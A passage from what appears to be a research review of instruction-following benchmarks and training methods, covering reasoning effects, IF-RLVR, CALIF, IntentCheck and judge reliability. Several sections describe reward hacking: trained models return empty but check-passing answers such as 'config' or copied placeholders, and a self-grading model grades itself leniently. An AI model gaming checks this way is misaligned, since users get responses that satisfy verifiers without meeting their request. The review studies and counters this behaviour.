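| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1 | 49.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4 | 64.7 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4 | 63.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
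| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0 | 72.5 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

Each of the nine differences is less than twice its standard error, even after accounting for both runs using the same prompts. All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with reasoning, but in Qwen's own figures, Qwen3-8B did 2 points better with it. Senthil Kumar had the models always pick the most probable next token, which may not suit a reasoning mode and could explain some of the disagreement.

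Reasoning changes the overall scores only slightly because larger gains and losses on different constraint types offset each other. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types by how reasoning affected the Qwen3 models. Five types that require counting or planning, such as word counts and letter counts, tended to improve. Nine types that require an exact form, such as using no commas or only capitals, got worse. Sorting the types by their results guarantees some such split in Qwen3, so the Hunyuan models are the real test. In all four, the same planning types gained 11 to 20 points and the same exact-form types lost 5 to 10.

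Longer answers explain much of the loss in compliance with step-by-step reasoning, because each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule such as "use no commas." Across the Qwen3 models, exact-form compliance fell by 8.5 points overall with reasoning, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. The smaller figure leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it may understate the total harm.

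The results on IFBench are very different. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's scores with reasoning (LLMBase's *Model Comparison*) and without it (Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)*) differ by 28 points, about seven times the standard error. Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, scores 43.3% without reasoning (LLMBase's *Claude 4 Opus (Non-reasoning) vs Claude 3 Opus*) and 53.7% with it (Dataconomy's *Claude 4 Opus (Reasoning)*). These sites republish results, apparently all from Artificial Analysis, so the test conditions should be similar within each pair.

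Without reasoning, model size seems to matter little on IFBench. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-4B at 33.3%, and LLMBase lists Qwen3.5-9B at 37.8%, slightly above the much larger Qwen3.6 model's 36.2%. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 39.7% for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which does not reason. Qwen's own scores for its 4B and 9B models are about 26 points higher, so they were probably measured with reasoning on. If so, turning reasoning on makes a bigger difference than the 17-point gap between Qwen3.5's smallest and largest models.

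The 2025 finding no longer holds as a general claim. Trained reasoning has little effect on IFEval totals and can greatly improve IFBench scores. A narrower version still holds, because reasoning can disrupt tasks that depend on exact form. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on manipulating individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 90% without reasoning and 82% with it. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma 4 31B on four tasks where scores were already near the maximum.

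There is little evidence on the very best models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does not let users turn reasoning off. Where users can turn it off, the model may not stop reasoning completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning visibly when told not to. A verifier could count that reasoning as part of the answer, which would lower the score with reasoning "off" and exaggerate the benefit of turning it on.

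### Why do the results differ?

The effect of reasoning on compliance depends partly on the mix of constraints. Many of IFBench's constraints require counting, ordering or keeping a ratio, and a model can use its reasoning to work out a solution before it answers. IFEval has many constraints on exact form, which a model can satisfy without planning but can break with a single token.

The reward used in training probably matters too. Fu and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics, not following constraints in the answer, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded only compliance with constraints. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone slightly raised a pretrained Qwen3-8B's IFBench score. Newer methods train the reasoning itself. *ImpRIF* (2026) trains models to work through the logical dependencies among constraints, and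 describes an earlier method, RAIF, that directly rewards the reasoning process.

Results also depend on which text must obey the constraint. A model told not to use commas can still use them in its reasoning if the verifier checks only the answer. If the ban covers everything the model writes, long reasoning will almost certainly break it. In MathIF, the four models that did not mark where their reasoning ended and their answer began generally complied less than others of similar size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, satisfied all the constraints on only 9% of prompts. Their training also differed, so the missing marker may not be the cause.

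Finally, a model can think about a constraint without checking its draft against it. Senthil Kumar used a separate model to score how relevant each part of the reasoning was to the constraint. The most relevant passage usually came in the first third, and for planning constraints its relevance hardly predicted whether the answer would comply. A model may therefore understand the rule early and still break it when it writes the answer. That would explain why repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning helped Qwen3-32B so much, and why self-review raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score by 17 points after reasoning alone had lowered it by 6.

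## Can a response pass every check and still fail the user?

DeepSeek V4 Pro received an IFBench prompt that asked for an explanation and required exactly five numbers in the response. It answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed the check because it contains five numbers. Yoon and colleagues, who published the case in October 2026, had three other models rate how well it answered the request, and it averaged 2 out of 10. Without the constraint, the model wrote a full explanation that averaged 9.3.

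The verifier's verdict was correct here. The wrong verdicts described earlier came from fixable bugs, such as a sentence counter that splits text at full stops inside computer code, but a better number counter would still pass "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The response satisfies the constraint as the verifier defines it (literal compliance) but does not give the user what the request and its constraints were meant to achieve (intent satisfaction).

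A response can also satisfy the intent and fail the check, like the email whose required last sentence was in bold type. Loose scoring corrects many such cases by cleaning up the response before checking it, but it can't detect that a response never answers the request. Intent is also harder to define for a benchmark than for a real user. Someone who asks for five numbers in an explanation probably wants five relevant figures. IFBench attaches most of its constraints to requests that other people wrote, so often no one had a reason to want the two together. One can at least assume that the user wants the request answered in a form that obeys the constraint.

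### Frontier models with and without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues scored each frontier model on IFBench for prompt-level loose accuracy, the usual metric, and for response quality. Response quality was the average of ratings from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges rated each response against the request without the constraint, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

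Models that complied more often tended to give lower-quality responses. To test whether these models were just worse at answering questions, Yoon and colleagues also had all the models answer the same requests without constraints. All of them scored high on quality. Adding the constraints lowered their scores, and the scores of the most compliant models fell the most.

Pyatkin and colleagues had noticed a similar tension in 2025. In their example, a tiramisu recipe may not use any word twice. Many models write a proper recipe and break the rule, whereas models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues also measured how compliance correlated with a judge's ratings in four existing models. The correlation was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B. Two equally capable models can therefore get different IFBench scores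 if they resolve such conflicts differently.

### Must a hard constraint cost some quality?

A recipe that never repeats a word will be worse than an ordinary recipe, whoever writes it. A model that follows this constraint is still doing what the user asked. The most compliant models follow such constraints most often, so their quality would drop the most even if each response were as good as its constraint allowed.

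The comparison with unconstrained requests cannot rule this out, because it shows that the compliant models can answer the requests but not how good a compliant answer could have been. The drop in quality could come mostly from the constraints themselves or mostly from how the model handles them.

On some IFBench prompts, a model cannot both follow the constraint and answer the request well. One constraint requires the model to repeat the request with a different first word and not answer it. Another requires it to output only the sentence that states the constraint and ignore everything else. A third requires it to copy a span of words from the prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts by hand to avoid forcing a choice between the request and the constraint, but these three constraint types still force one. IFBench has 58 types. If all were equally common, and obeying these three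 lowered the rating from 9 to 1, a fully compliant model would lose about 0.4 points on average. That could strengthen the correlation between compliance and low quality, but it could not produce a drop of several points.

The ratings also penalize some answers that a user would want. One IFBench constraint requires the model to choose from a list of options without explaining its choice. A judge that has not seen this constraint will probably rate the bare choice low for depth. Response quality therefore covers only part of intent satisfaction, because it leaves out whether the user wanted the answer in that form.

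Cases in which two responses satisfy the same constraint are more informative. One prompt in Yoon and colleagues' paper asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before IF-RLVR, a model gave a three-sentence explanation that passed, and the judge scored it 7 out of 10. After IF-RLVR, the model answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1. Another prompt asks for definitions of four musical forms, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The model trained with IF-RLVR passed by listing the four names without defining them. A version trained with a different reward also passed, and it defined all four.

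Yoon and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but their averages show the same pattern. On prompts that a model passed both before and after IF-RLVR, the average quality of its responses fell by 1.26 points. The model had already produced better answers that met the same constraints, so the constraints cannot have forced the drop. Much of the loss in these small models was therefore avoidable. Yoon and colleagues did not make this comparison for the frontier models, so the avoidable share there is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by collecting many compliant responses to each prompt and using the best-rated one as the standard.

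*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* tests constraints that should not make a problem harder. The researchers took problems that a model had solved and described five features of each successful answer, such as its length, method and keywords. They then gave the model the same problems with those features as constraints. The earlier answers would have met all of them, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of the problems again. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% overall and only 50.8% of the coding problems, despite an instruction-level IFEval score of 90.9%.

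Some of those failures had nothing to do with the constraints. Six models also received the mathematics problems in longer wording with no constraints added, and on average solved 94.6% of the ones they had solved before. With constraints, they solved 89.4%, so about half of the failures might have occurred after any change of wording. Telling the models to put the correct solution first hardly helped. In another experiment, which required up to 16 keywords, models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints, the only figure a verifier-based benchmark would report, but solved only 84% of the problems.

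*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) also found that adding formatting instructions to standard tests lowered scores, by 6 to 10 points on MMLU. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 93% on single school mathematics problems without a formatting instruction and 27% on chains of three problems with one. This comparison exaggerates the instruction's effect, because a model that solves each problem 93% of the time, independently, would get three in a row right only about 80% of the time. The formatting instruction may explain much of the remaining gap, though chained problems may also be harder in other ways.

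An easy constraint may have little effect on accuracy. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) had nine models explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis, in exactly 35 words. Three judge models scored word count and accuracy separately. The correlation between the two scores was 0.19, which is not statistically significant, and Baxi concludes that they are independent. The evidence for this is weak because the judges agreed on accuracy only slightly more often than chance would predict, and such noisy ratings can hide a real correlation. The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested and how many experiments it ran. Still, the results show no sign of a trade-off, presumably because 35 words are enough to explain photosynthesis. Separate scores also show whether a bad response missed the word count or got the science wrong.

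### How training leads to empty answers

A short piece of probability theory explains what the usual training reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every response, so for a good response, both terms in the numerator must be high. The first is high if the response satisfies the constraint, and the second is high if the response is a plausible reply to the request. IF-RLVR's reward covers only the first term, so "Agenda agenda" could earn the full reward as a notice about a staff meeting. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

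Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B after DPO. IF-RLVR raised average compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered average quality from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell in all five settings. The prompts that reject an answer by design could explain at most a few tenths of a point of the drop in average quality.

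The responses also became much shorter, with Qwen3-1.7B's average falling from 485 tokens to 152. Shorter responses can meet some constraints more easily, because a one-word response, for example, cannot repeat any word six times. If the few responses that pass a hard constraint tend to be short, GRPO will make short responses more common. The results by type of constraint fit this explanation. Compliance rose most on word-level constraints, where the models had started lowest, and the responses to those constraints also lost the most quality and became much shorter.

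When a constraint sets a minimum length, a model can meet it by repeating itself. Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The constraints require at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and did no calculation.

Pyatkin and colleagues found that IF-RLVR lowered Tülu 3 8B's response quality on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on tests with definite answers fell much less, from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU and from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K. The model apparently kept most of its knowledge but became worse at writing useful answers.

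The same pattern appears in the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 family, which includes three pairs of models from before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues found that in all three pairs, the later model had higher compliance and lower quality. The training also included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause, but those tasks did not prevent the decline in quality.

Training on constraints can also make a model harder to improve at mathematics. Wei and colleagues found that after IF-RLVR, models more often began by stating an answer instead of working step by step. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the chance of at least one correct solution fell with either 4 or 32 attempts. The response's first token changed the most. When the researchers controlled the opening, the chance of a correct solution changed, so the opening was at least partly responsible.

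They then trained the same model on mathematics. Its results improved, but after 20 steps only 1.6% of prompts produced a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, down from 33.6%. GRPO learns only from such mixtures, so few prompts remained useful for further training. Each experiment used a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

One safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. When Yoon and colleagues made this penalty strong enough for Qwen3-1.7B to keep its original quality, the model's compliance rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. The penalty applies to any change in the model's behaviour, including the changes needed to follow constraints properly. Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking.

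### Adding a preference model's score

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a second reward from a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people would like. If V is the verifier's reward and S is the preference model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
F = V if V ≤ 0.

They chose 7 because it is close to the preference model's average score. On a prompt with one constraint, a compliant response earns 2 if the preference model scores it above 7 and 0.5 if not. A response that breaks the constraint earns 0, however good it is. A response that just repeats keywords therefore still scores higher than a proper answer that breaks the constraint, but lower than one that follows it.

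| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval 2. The model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting instruction-following scores as slightly lower. The combined run also used 8 responses per prompt instead of the standard 16, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference.

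The reward formula partly explains the lower compliance. If V counts the constraints satisfied, a response that the preference model rates highly receives a reward of 2 for meeting one constraint, while a response it rates poorly receives 1.5 for meeting two. The model being trained can therefore increase its reward by violating a constraint to get a higher preference rating. The method also requires running a second model throughout training.

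### IntentCheck and its trap instructions

Guo and colleagues made an adequate answer a condition of any reward at all. Their method, IFDecorator, includes a step called IntentCheck, in which a judge model decides whether the response does what the instruction was for. The judge sees the instruction without its strict constraints, so it can't mistake compliance for an answer. The final reward is

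R = V_T ∧ V_H,

where V_T is the IntentCheck verdict and V_H is the verdict on the constraints, from code and a model judge. The symbol ∧ means "and", so R is 1 only if both verdicts are 1. Under the combined reward of Pyatkin and colleagues, a compliant but empty response still earns something. Here it earns nothing.

To measure reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions, on which a model that cheats is likely to leave a recognizable trace. One asks for a blog post title in double angular brackets, "like <<title>>". A cheating model returns "<<title>>" itself. Programs look for copied placeholders like this one, as well as dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The exploit rate is

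(1 / |T|) · Σ 1[response to I matches at least one exploit pattern], summed over each instruction I in T,

where T is the set of trap instructions and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The traps play no part in the reward. If they did, a model could learn to avoid the listed patterns and cheat in some other way, and the exploit rate would no longer reveal much.

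IntentCheck lowered the exploit rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When Guo and colleagues trained a model using only code checks, the rate peaked at 65.7%, so the 14.5% must describe a much milder case. One model trained without IntentCheck had to classify a review of a permanently closed restaurant as positive or negative, using capitals, italics and few instances of the letter "y". It answered "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with three of the phrases in italics, and never classified the review.

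IntentCheck appears to lower compliance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on IFEval after training with the full method and 90.0% after training without IntentCheck. Some of those extra 6 points presumably came from responses that no user would want, so the real loss may be smaller.

The judge also needs a lot of compute. Guo and colleagues used eight processors to train the 7B model and eight more to run the 32B judge. A 7B judge still reduced exploits substantially, but the trained model's average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 to 64.7, whereas it rose slightly to 67.2 with the 32B judge. A low exploit rate also doesn't guarantee good answers, since a bad response such as "config" might not match any of the four patterns.

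### CALIF's limited bonus

Yoon and colleagues tried to protect quality without a judge. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), estimates the term that IF-RLVR leaves out, p(y | x). It uses a frozen copy of the model from before training, which a KL penalty already requires. The copy receives only the request and calculates how predictable each token of the response is:

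ℓ(y) = (1 / |y|) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

Here |y| is the number of tokens and π is the frozen model's probability for each token, given the request and the earlier tokens. The result is never above 0, and values closer to 0 mean a more predictable response. A value of −1.25 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 29% per token.

Simply rewarding high likelihood made matters worse. Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

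CALIF therefore gives a bonus only within a range, which it sets separately for each prompt. Before training, the model answers once with the constraint and once without it. The likelihood of the first answer, ℓ₀, is the lower bound, and that of the second, ℓ₁, is the upper bound. Both are calculated from the request alone. If v is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

r = v if ℓ < ℓ₀,
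r = v + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and v > 0,
r = 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁.

A response within the range that satisfies no constraint also earns 0. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

One prompt in Yoon and colleagues' paper asks the model to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B's answer has a likelihood of −1.25, which can serve as ℓ₀. Suppose ℓ₁ is −0.75 and that the three responses below all pass the emoji check. The first two likelihoods come from Yoon and colleagues, and the third response is invented.

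| Response | Likelihood | Position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on relativistic speed, then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." | −5.05 | below the range | 1.0 |
| A full explanation | −0.84 | within the range | 1.1 |
| The same sentence about light, twenty times | −0.30 | above the range | 0 |

GRPO enlarges the small gap between 1.0 and 1.1 by dividing by the standard deviation. If the group contained only the first two responses, their advantages would be −1 and +1. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, which may help explain why CALIF worked with every bonus Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. With all three responses in the group, the advantages are +0.60, +0.81 and −1.41, so training still reinforces the nearly empty answer, though less than the full one.

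Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn to see whether both were necessary.

| Qwen3-1.7B trained with | Compliance | Quality | Likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2 | 4.0 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.4 | 2.2 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus direct likelihood reward | 36.8 | 1.9 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.2 | −6.83 | 106 |
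| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.5 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.0 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model wrote very short answers again. Without the upper bound, it wrote longer and more predictable ones, and quality fell by half a point. Only the full method improved compliance without lowering quality.

Across all five settings, CALIF raised average compliance from 27.0% to 34.6%, and its responses scored 4.6 for quality. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared CALIF's responses with those from ordinary IF-RLVR. It preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and IF-RLVR's in 222, and the rest were ties.

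CALIF loses more than half of IF-RLVR's gain in compliance. Many of the lost passes would have been empty answers, but the method probably also discourages some good ones. When the untrained model ignores a hard constraint, ℓ₀ is the likelihood of an ordinary answer. A sincere attempt to explain something using only words of prime-numbered length would be much less likely, so it would fall below the range and receive no more reward than "config".

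The upper bound has a drawback too, because it assumes that the untrained model already answers the request well. A better answer gets no reward if it is more predictable than the original. CALIF may therefore be more useful for preserving quality than for raising it. Yoon and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They also tried giving the bonus to responses that a judge rated above average.

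| Model | Bonus based on | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | The untrained model as judge | 28.1 | 4.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | The untrained model as judge | 39.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 41.0 | 5.3 |

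CALIF had the highest compliance for both models, and training with the larger judge gave the highest quality. The quality comparison favours the judges, because the final ratings used the same instructions the judges used in training. CALIF also did better on most measures in three rubric-graded benchmarks, and it doesn't require running a 30B model alongside the one being trained.

A judge that changes during training can introduce another kind of reward hacking. *Soft-SVeRL* describes a setup in which one model both writes the responses and grades them. The model raised its measured reward by grading more leniently, without writing better responses. Keeping the judge fixed prevents this, but a model can still learn which faults the judge misses.

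## Do these scores show that more capable models do what people mean?

When models differ widely in strength, the ones that satisfy more verifiable constraints also tend to be better at following instructions that no program can check, such as keeping up a persona or writing for a particular audience. This correlation is much weaker among the leading models, and training only on verifiable constraints can make a model worse at following other kinds of instructions.

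### Six leading models on MultiChallenge

Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 comparison of six frontier models includes MultiChallenge, a benchmark graded with rubrics (written criteria) instead of verifiers. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which also uses it, MultiChallenge has 273 conversations averaging five turns. They test whether a model follows earlier instructions, remembers what the user has told it, edits successive versions of a text reliably and avoids contradicting itself. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in the first message and ask for a dessert recipe in the fifth.

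| Model | IFEval rank | IFBench rank | MultiChallenge rank | MultiChallenge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4 | 3 | 3 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 54.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

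ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones, and unrelated rankings tend to give values near 0. The squared differences from the MultiChallenge ranks add up to 38 for IFEval and 14 for IFBench, so ρ is −0.09 for IFEval and 0.60 for IFBench.

IFBench looks like the better predictor, but six models are too few to establish that. Two unrelated rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least as strong as IFBench's 0.60, in either direction, about one time in four, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.89. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 changes the correlation from 0.60 to 0.30 for IFBench and from −0.09 to −0.90 for IFEval. The other five models are within 2.2 points of each other on IFEval, so their order is mostly chance, and the −0.90 does not mean that satisfying constraints makes a model bad at conversation.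 Their order on MultiChallenge is uncertain too, since a score near 60% on 273 conversations has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Fourteen models of varying strength

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their 14 models range from Qwen3.5-4B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides its program-checked conversations, ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with instructions about meaning, such as staying in character as a tour guide. The tasks average 6.8 criteria each. Three model judges graded about four fifths of the criteria, and programs checked the rest.

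The models satisfied 90.6% of these criteria, compared with 37.5% of the verifiable constraints in the other half of the benchmark. They met all of a task's criteria in 53.0% to 76.5% of cases. The rankings on the two halves correlated at 0.92, far too high to be due to chance with 14 models.

The way Xu and colleagues ran the models may have exaggerated the agreement. The five proprietary models reasoned before answering, while eight of the nine open-weight models did not. Reasoning greatly improves compliance on the program-checked half, and if it also helps on the other half, it would have raised the same models' scores on both. The correlation also can't show that skill with constraints causes skill with other instructions, since a generally stronger model would do better at both.

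Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the verifiable constraints and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the other criteria. But Opus had an advantage on those criteria because it wrote them and their tasks, supplied the responses that proved each task solvable, and was one of the three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked sixth on the verifiable constraints and third on the rest, may have benefited from its similarity to Opus.

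These results can be reconciled with the finding by Yoon and colleagues that frontier models with higher compliance tend to write worse answers, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared only frontier models and rated the same responses for compliance and quality, so a hard constraint could make the answer worse. Xu and colleagues compared strong models with weak ones and scored the two skills on separate tasks.

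### AdvancedIF and AGENTIF

Two harder benchmarks come closer to what users and developers ask for. The first, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,645 prompts written by experts, each with up to 20 criteria. It includes only prompts on which a model had already failed. Some prompts are single requests with at least six instructions, some depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and some come with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from an application's developer.

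One of the experts' rubrics, from the data used to train a judge, requires five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with two trails from the previous answer replaced. A program could count the hikes but would struggle to tell whether the new trails were real replacements. Rubric-graded tests therefore overlap with tests of verifiable constraints, which is one reason to expect some correlation between their scores.

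A response passes only if it meets every criterion, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. The results are from November 2025, with reasoning turned on for models that offer it.

| Model | Single request | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
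| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company, by 15 points for OpenAI and 6 for Google. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF Leaderboard* lists a higher score, 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. But the leaderboard covers only two models, both from Microsoft, and doesn't show that its scoring matches the original, so this score is weak evidence of the current record.

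The second benchmark, *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), tests models on instructions for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Its 707 instructions combine user requests with system prompts from 50 real applications, and they average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Code checks some constraints and GPT-4o judges others. For the rest, GPT-4o finds the relevant passage and code checks it.

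On AGENTIF, OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied the highest share of individual constraints, 59.8%, and QwQ-32B followed the highest share of entire instructions, 27.2%. GPT-4o scored 87.0 on IFEval but satisfied only 58.5% of AGENTIF's constraints. Scores also differ much less between models on AGENTIF than on IFEval. Llama 3.1 scored 53.6% on AGENTIF at 8B and 56.3% at 70B, and two 7B models that academic researchers had trained specifically to follow instructions scored about the same as an ordinary Mistral 7B.

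GPT-4o satisfied 80.8% of constraints implied by examples, 58.0% of those stated plainly, and 35.1% of those that applied only under some condition. Models can evidently pick up some unstated requirements, though copying the pattern of an example may be easier for reasons unrelated to inferring what someone wants.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But *Instruction Capacity* (2026) still reports a best result below 30% for following entire instructions. Newer tests of agents suggest that the problem persists. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding over several turns, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 78.6% on what appear to be single constraints and 8.7% on meeting all of them together. *OneDayAgent* (2026) uses AgentIF-OneDay, a separate benchmark of everyday tasks, some of which require an agent to infer unstated instructions. OpenAI's Codex,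 running GPT-5.5, scored 0.664 out of 1 overall on this benchmark.

### Does practice with constraints help with other instructions?

Training experiments can test whether learning to satisfy constraints makes a model better at following instructions in general, which comparisons between models cannot. Yoon and colleagues tested this on three rubric-graded benchmarks: the single requests from AdvancedIF, FollowBench, which adds constraints one level at a time, and ComplexBench, which links constraints through conditions and sequences. Nine measures and five model settings gave them 45 comparisons between a trained model and its starting model.

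IF-RLVR beat the starting model in only 14 of the 45 comparisons. CALIF, which adds a bonus for plausible answers to the request, beat it in 40. The table shows the average change in points across the five settings for six of the nine measures.

| Measure | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| ComplexBench, format and length | +2.6 | +1.0 |
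| ComplexBench, word use | −4.3 | +1.9 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | −3.9 | +2.8 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness and accuracy | −6.3 | −0.1 |

IF-RLVR helped mainly with format and length, which most resemble its training constraints. It lowered the scores for word use, meaning and usefulness in all five settings. Six of its 14 wins came from one model, Qwen3-4B with reasoning, so a stronger starting model that reasons may be harmed less. CALIF did not make answers more useful on average, and three of its five losses were in usefulness.

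The 45 comparisons are not independent, because several measures score the same responses, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that constraint scores reflect a general ability to follow instructions, because the same training had sharply raised compliance on IFBench. *LIFT* similarly found that training on IFTrain lowered AdvancedIF scores.

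Training can also raise a model's AdvancedIF score while barely changing its IFEval score. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from a model that checked responses against rubrics. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1, more than three times the standard error of the difference, while its IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0. The IFEval score had little room to rise, but a developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training did nothing.

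### How reliable are the judges?

Rubric-graded tests cover more of what people want, but their scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Harada and colleagues measured how much these mistakes can affect scores by grading ManyIFEval responses with both programs and GPT-4o.

| Constraints per prompt | Programs | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 21.3 | 65.7 |

The judge overstated the success rate by 24 percentage points with five constraints and 44 with ten. The overstatement may have grown because more responses failed, not because the judge became less accurate. With five constraints, 42.6% of responses failed, and to overstate success by 24.1 points the judge must have passed at least 57% of those failures. With ten, the same calculation gives 56%. These constraints involve a lot of counting, which programs do better than models, so judges may be more accurate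 on tone or relevance.

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on a much wider range of constraints. They collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions. Where no evaluation script existed, people decided whether each response followed each constraint. The researchers ranked one response above another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one.

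Without ties, Kendall's correlation is the share of such pairs that a judge puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The table also shows F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect judge would get 1 in every column.

| Judge | Ranking (Kendall) | Constraints followed (F1) | Constraints violated (F1) |
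|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
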